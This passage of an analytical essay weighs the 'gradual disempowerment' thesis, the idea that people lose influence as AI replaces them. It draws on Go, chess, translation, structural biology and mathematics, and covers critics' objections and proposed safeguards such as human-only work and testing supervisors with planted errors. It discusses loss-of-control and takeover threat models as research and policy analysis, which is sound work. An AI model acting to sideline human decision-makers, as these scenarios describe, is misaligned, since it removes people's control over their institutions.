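A mathematician can achieve more with AI while mathematicians as a group have less say over their subject. Thousands of them signed the declaration against using open problems as benchmarks, but the companies were free to ignore it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, defines human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment." People also act together, so agency can rise or fall at three levels. A person can choose well within a task, such as picking a move or spotting an adenoma. The members of a field can steer it by deciding what counts as good work, whom to admit and which questions to pursue. People in general can influence society through votes, work, spending and protests.

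| | Choices within the task | Control of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | Better openings, no clear change later in the game | Still run the tournaments, but engines judge the moves |
| Structural biologists | Probably find structures faster | Still choose their own questions |
| Translators | Work faster, with fewer choices of their own | Agencies and clients increasingly set the terms |
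| Mathematicians | More results with AI, unaided reasoning unmeasured | AI companies choose which famous problems to attack |

None of the studies of these fields measured influence over society.

Go professionals now choose better openings than they did in 2015, but they no longer decide which openings are good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than their predecessors, yet their cultures are marginal within modern states. The paper uses the term relative disempowerment for cases where people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. If people's total income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall from 100% to 3%. They could buy more of most things and still be outbid for land.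 In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) summarises another distinction, from Bales (2024). AI could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding the future. Go engines have largely disenfranchised professionals in opening theory, a loss similar to the one Lee Sedol describes, but they don't dominate or incapacitate anyone.

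People can take a machine's advice without losing agency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Deferring becomes a problem if, for example, it gives people a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really their own. A Go player who copies KataGo's opening because she wants to win has neither problem.

### The reassuring argument

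Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's creators, was delighted to learn that human players had improved, and told Dharna and colleagues that he looked forward to more cases of "superhuman AI teaching us new things." Someone who shares his optimism might extend it to society like this:

1. Machines surpassed the best human players.
2. The players went on playing, improved and kept control of their institutions.
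3. The reasons for this also hold in other fields and in society as a whole.
4. People will therefore keep their agency as AI surpasses them elsewhere.

Machines certainly surpassed the players at choosing moves, though not the officials at running a federation.

Players mostly kept playing, improved, and kept control of their rules and titles. But Lee Sedol quit, and the correspondence chess federation struggles to fill its championship final. The measured improvement in Go is in the opening, and elite chess players stopped improving a few years after engines became unbeatable. Players did keep control, but no machine or company tried to take it from them.

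The argument depends most on the claim that the same reasons hold elsewhere, but at least four of them do not hold for most paid work.

Games exist for the people who play them, and spectators want to see people compete. But hospitals serve patients, most of whom would gladly accept a cure that no doctor understood.

Tournament organisers can also ban machines without losing out to rivals who allow them, since hardly anyone wants to watch games played with engines. But a translation agency that banned AI would lose clients to cheaper competitors.

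Little outside a game of Go depends on its result, so Shin Jin-seo put nobody else at risk when he gave back 14 points to KataGo. But people might die if a coastal town ignored the best hurricane model to preserve its forecasters' independence. Higher stakes increase the pressure to defer to the machine and often strengthen the reasons for doing so.

Finally, machines surpassed these players in only one field, and people kept their influence everywhere else. Hiroyuki Miura could turn to an independent committee, and Hans Niemann to an American court. Sponsors had money from other businesses, and Lee found work at a university. If AI had overtaken lawyers, executives and professors in the same few years, players would have had fewer places to go for help.

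The argument therefore fails for most of the economy. Its conclusion may still be true, since people could keep their agency for reasons unrelated to games, such as constitutions or ownership of AI companies.

Elections may be the most important activity that resembles a tournament. Many people value voting partly because citizens do it themselves. The law allows only people to vote, and officials can enforce this at polling stations. But millions of people have to live with the result, and voters can ask an AI system for advice beforehand, just as Go players study with KataGo before a game. Keeping AI out of the polling station protects the act of voting but doesn't ensure that voters have made up their own minds.

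### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over society step by step, without any AI system seizing power. The core of their argument, which *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* also puts in a few lines, is that social systems serve people mostly because people are useful to them. In simplified form:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
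2. AI can replace people in these roles, which removes the need.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt AI, even if they would prefer not to.
4. People's remaining safeguards, such as votes and consumer choice, weaken as well.
5. People could therefore lose their influence over society, perhaps permanently.

#### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need their participation, and the games support this view more than they support the optimists. Go federations and sponsors kept serving human players after machines could produce better games, but they still needed those players because they had nothing to show without them. Translation agencies began to need translators less and offered them worse terms.

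David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, applies this to governments. He told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, democracies prospered because educated, free citizens made their countries richer and their armies stronger.

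The best existing test is states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments become less responsive. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points to Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway shows that a government with a large outside income can still serve its people, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. Neither games nor oil states can show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody.

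#### Can AI remove the need?

The case of translators shows that machines can reduce demand for a skill even when they do worse work. Structural biologists were able to move to other questions when a machine took over one of their tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect such moves to become harder, because AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. These cases can't test that prediction, because most of the machines involved did only one job. The AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 are more general, but mathematicians have had them for only a few months.

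National wage figures could be falsely reassuring, because wages can rise while workers' share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays 60% of it to workers. If AI doubles production while the workers' share falls to 40%, total wages rise from $60 to $80, but the owners' income triples from $40 to $120. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that technology which lowered workers' share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies examined.

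In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages also rise at first, but they collapse before AI can do every task. A few years of rising wages would fit both this model and a future in which workers continue to prosper.

### When adopting a machine is barely a choice

The cases best support the claim that competition drives adoption. A Korean Go professional could have refused to use an engine after 2017, but would have been at a disadvantage. Players with access to engines improved more than those away on military service, by over half the usual gap between a winner and a loser.

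Suppose two equally strong players compete for $100. Each dislikes studying with an engine enough to pay $5 to avoid it, and a player who studies while the other abstains wins 60% of the time. After subtracting the $5, a player's expected reward is:

| | Opponent abstains | Opponent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Player abstains | $50 | $40 |
| Player studies | $55 | $45 |

Each player does better by studying, whatever the other does. So both study, and both end up with $45 instead of $50. They had little choice about using engines, since the alternative was to lose income or find another career. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue in a study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

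Some professionals choose more freely. Shin treats KataGo as a puzzle worth solving, so he might study with it even if nobody else did. Spectators may also prefer the better play. The problem with compelled adoption is that it would change how a community works even if every member preferred the old way.

Go organisers ban engines during games, so competition forces professionals to train with an engine but not to let it choose their moves in play. Most companies face no similar ban. Kulveit and colleagues expect a firm that insists on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI make more of the decisions. To stay in business, companies may then have to give AI control over decisions as well as use it as a tool.

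Competition pushes people most strongly to adopt a machine where its work is good enough for the customer, and it does not force them to use the machine for everything. AlphaFold's predictions are free, yet few structural biologists trust them enough to skip the experiment. A scientist who published a wrong structure would gain little from having saved a few months.

### Whether the other safeguards would weaken

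The cases provide little evidence for or against the claim that people's remaining safeguards would weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If a government responds to lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, it solves an economic problem but creates a political risk, because citizens come to depend on the government while it depends less on them.

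Skills can also fade. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people lose some of their capacity for judgment each time a government bypasses them. Eventually they still have votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to challenge the machines' decisions.

Medicine and mathematics show small signs of this, though they are a long way from citizens losing control of a state. The Polish doctors may have become worse at examining patients without AI, although the Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that people will stop investing in skills before machines fully replace them, and in the MIT survey many young mathematicians said they were less likely to stay. OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund the development of standards for AI-generated mathematics, which could let them influence how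 mathematicians judge their products.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reasonably argues that delegating decisions is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Go players meet all three conditions, because they can close KataGo, download another engine, or change the tournament rules. Mathematicians still decide whom to hire and what to publish, but if a company withdrew its strongest system, they would have only a few alternatives.

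### Objections and replies

Critics of the thesis raise several objections, and the cases bear on some of them.

#### People would still own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, argues that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earn something, governments can tax it.

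Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that property and taxes protect people only if a state enforces them, so people would depend heavily on the state continuing to support them. He also doubted that nominal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The critic replied that people's property already depends completely on the state.

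Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet missed out on most of the new wealth. He admits that the future of property rights is "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story" and that people might keep a small share forever. Ownership is a real safeguard that the Go players never had. But most people own little capital, so it would protect them only through taxes and redistribution.

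#### A few people would gain power instead

The critic agrees that most people could lose influence but expects power to pass to a small group of officials, executives and investors. These people could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to stop it. The critic assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, meaning that AI reliably does what its operators intend. In that case, the critic guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

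Kulveit expects the AI systems of governments and companies to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. He again uses kings as his example of rulers who kept their titles but lost their power. Another commenter objected that English kings hardly lost power gradually. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed.

This history supports neither side well, because kings lost power partly through violence and partly because others had become more useful to the state. The Go federations can't settle the question either, because nobody has competed with their officials for power. For anyone outside the small group at the top, losing power to other people could be nearly as bad as losing it to machines.

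#### There would be time to respond

*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons to doubt that the problem is urgent. One is that slow changes leave time for a response, and advanced AI could help people find one. The guide also describes why people might wait too long. A bank or politician who adopts AI first becomes more successful, so competitors copy them. By the time a company's board wants to overrule its AI, any attempt to do so may lower the share price.

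Translators' employment was already suffering in the 2010s, which gave plenty of warning, but no institution reversed the trend. That counts against the idea that gradual problems get solved because they leave time to respond. However, translators are a small profession, and their clients gained from lower prices. A loss that affected nearly everyone would give far more people a reason to act.

#### People would fight back

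Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as passive. He argues that they describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes resistance that slows the process. People who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it does. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Professionals threatened by AI are also often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than workers displaced in the past.

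He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, so neither is likely to follow the American path exactly.

The mathematicians' declaration is a good example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind, but it has not yet stopped any company from doing anything. His historical examples are also mixed, since he concedes that the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811–12, often had little lasting direct effect.

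Kulveit and colleagues also address national differences. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. This danger would be smaller if the large powers agreed on common limits, which is why the paper strongly emphasizes international coordination.

#### Handing over control might be good

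AI that served people's interests could govern better than selfish and poorly informed humans, and the critic thinks refusing its help could be a grave mistake. The hurricane model is a small example, since a town that trusts it will usually prepare better. 80,000 Hours accepts that some futures in which AI runs society could look like a utopia.

Much depends on whose interests the AI serves. Some people propose giving every citizen a personal AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a defender of the thesis, supports the idea but argues that it is not enough, because companies and states would have representatives too and could afford more computing power for them. A company's AI systems could also be designed to work together, while millions of citizens' representatives would first have to settle disagreements among the people they represent.

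Cheap access to AI may not protect people in such conflicts the way it helps Go players. An amateur with a home computer can check a champion's moves because the engine only has to be better than people. But if a citizen's AI negotiates against a company's, the side with the stronger system has the advantage, even if both systems are far beyond human ability.

### What institutions could try

No one in these cases set out to test ways of preserving agency, so the cases can suggest measures worth trying but can't prove that those measures work.

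| Measure | Where the idea comes from | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve some work for people alone | Tournament bans | Fairly good for games, mixed for medicine |
| Have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's | Go players, who check their moves after the game | Suggestive, with no direct test in these fields |
| Keep several systems available, including a free one | KataGo and its rivals | One clear case with nothing to compare it to |
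| Use separate programs to produce work and to check it | Mathematics | Strong in principle, but with little experience of AI's hardest proofs |
| Let practitioners decide when to use the machine | Structural biologists and translators | Weak, since the two fields differ in many ways |
| Test regularly whether people can still do the work | Colonoscopies without AI | The tests are feasible, but nobody knows if they preserve skill |

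Some of these measures reduce performance. If AI raises doctors' detection rate by eight percentage points, turning it off for one examination in ten lowers the average rate by 0.8 points. That is worth doing only if practicing without the AI prevents larger losses when the system fails or makes mistakes. Showing doctors the AI's marks after they have inspected each part of the bowel would avoid most of that loss, so a hospital should probably try that first.

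Institutions also need to know whether the people assigned to supervise AI are really doing so. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* says that figures on AI use can't show this, because the same amount of use can make people more or less powerful. It suggests testing supervisors with some outputs that they should reject. For example, a translation agency could insert 20 serious errors into a month's machine drafts. If an editor caught only three, the agency would know that the editor was mostly approving whatever arrived. One commenter warns that supervisors may also notice an error and keep quiet, for instance because their employer fears legal liability, so the test would also have to track what the organisation does about each error.

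In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking control over collective decisions by looking at the smallest groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form such a group, so there are ten. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people, and the average number of people per group falls from 3 to 1.8. The process ends when a single smallest group can settle every question.

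AI can also gain influence without a vote. If it picks the three proposals that the committee sees, all five voters are still human, so counting the members wouldn't reveal the AI's influence. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way in which people lose agency. Counting the members of Go federations would likewise show no loss of human agency, although engines now strongly influence which openings professionals consider.

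Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments set a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations check whether they could return those decisions to people. They base these proposals on a mathematical model, not on evidence that such rules work. Tournament bans show that people can maintain such a rule for decades, but under much easier conditions.

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as mostly temporary, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. They also want stronger democratic processes and AI systems whose work people can understand, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

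Rules that protect human agency may work better if they are adopted early. Chess players were already barred from taking advice during a game before computers played well, so organisers only had to apply that rule to computers. Norway likewise had democratic institutions before its oil money arrived. Two favourable examples are weak evidence, but a rule is plausibly easier to adopt before anyone's income depends on breaking it. Hospitals can still set rules for how doctors will practise without AI before a generation has trained with it from the start. Translation agencies have already based their prices on machine drafts, so they would lose clients if they adopted a similar rule now.
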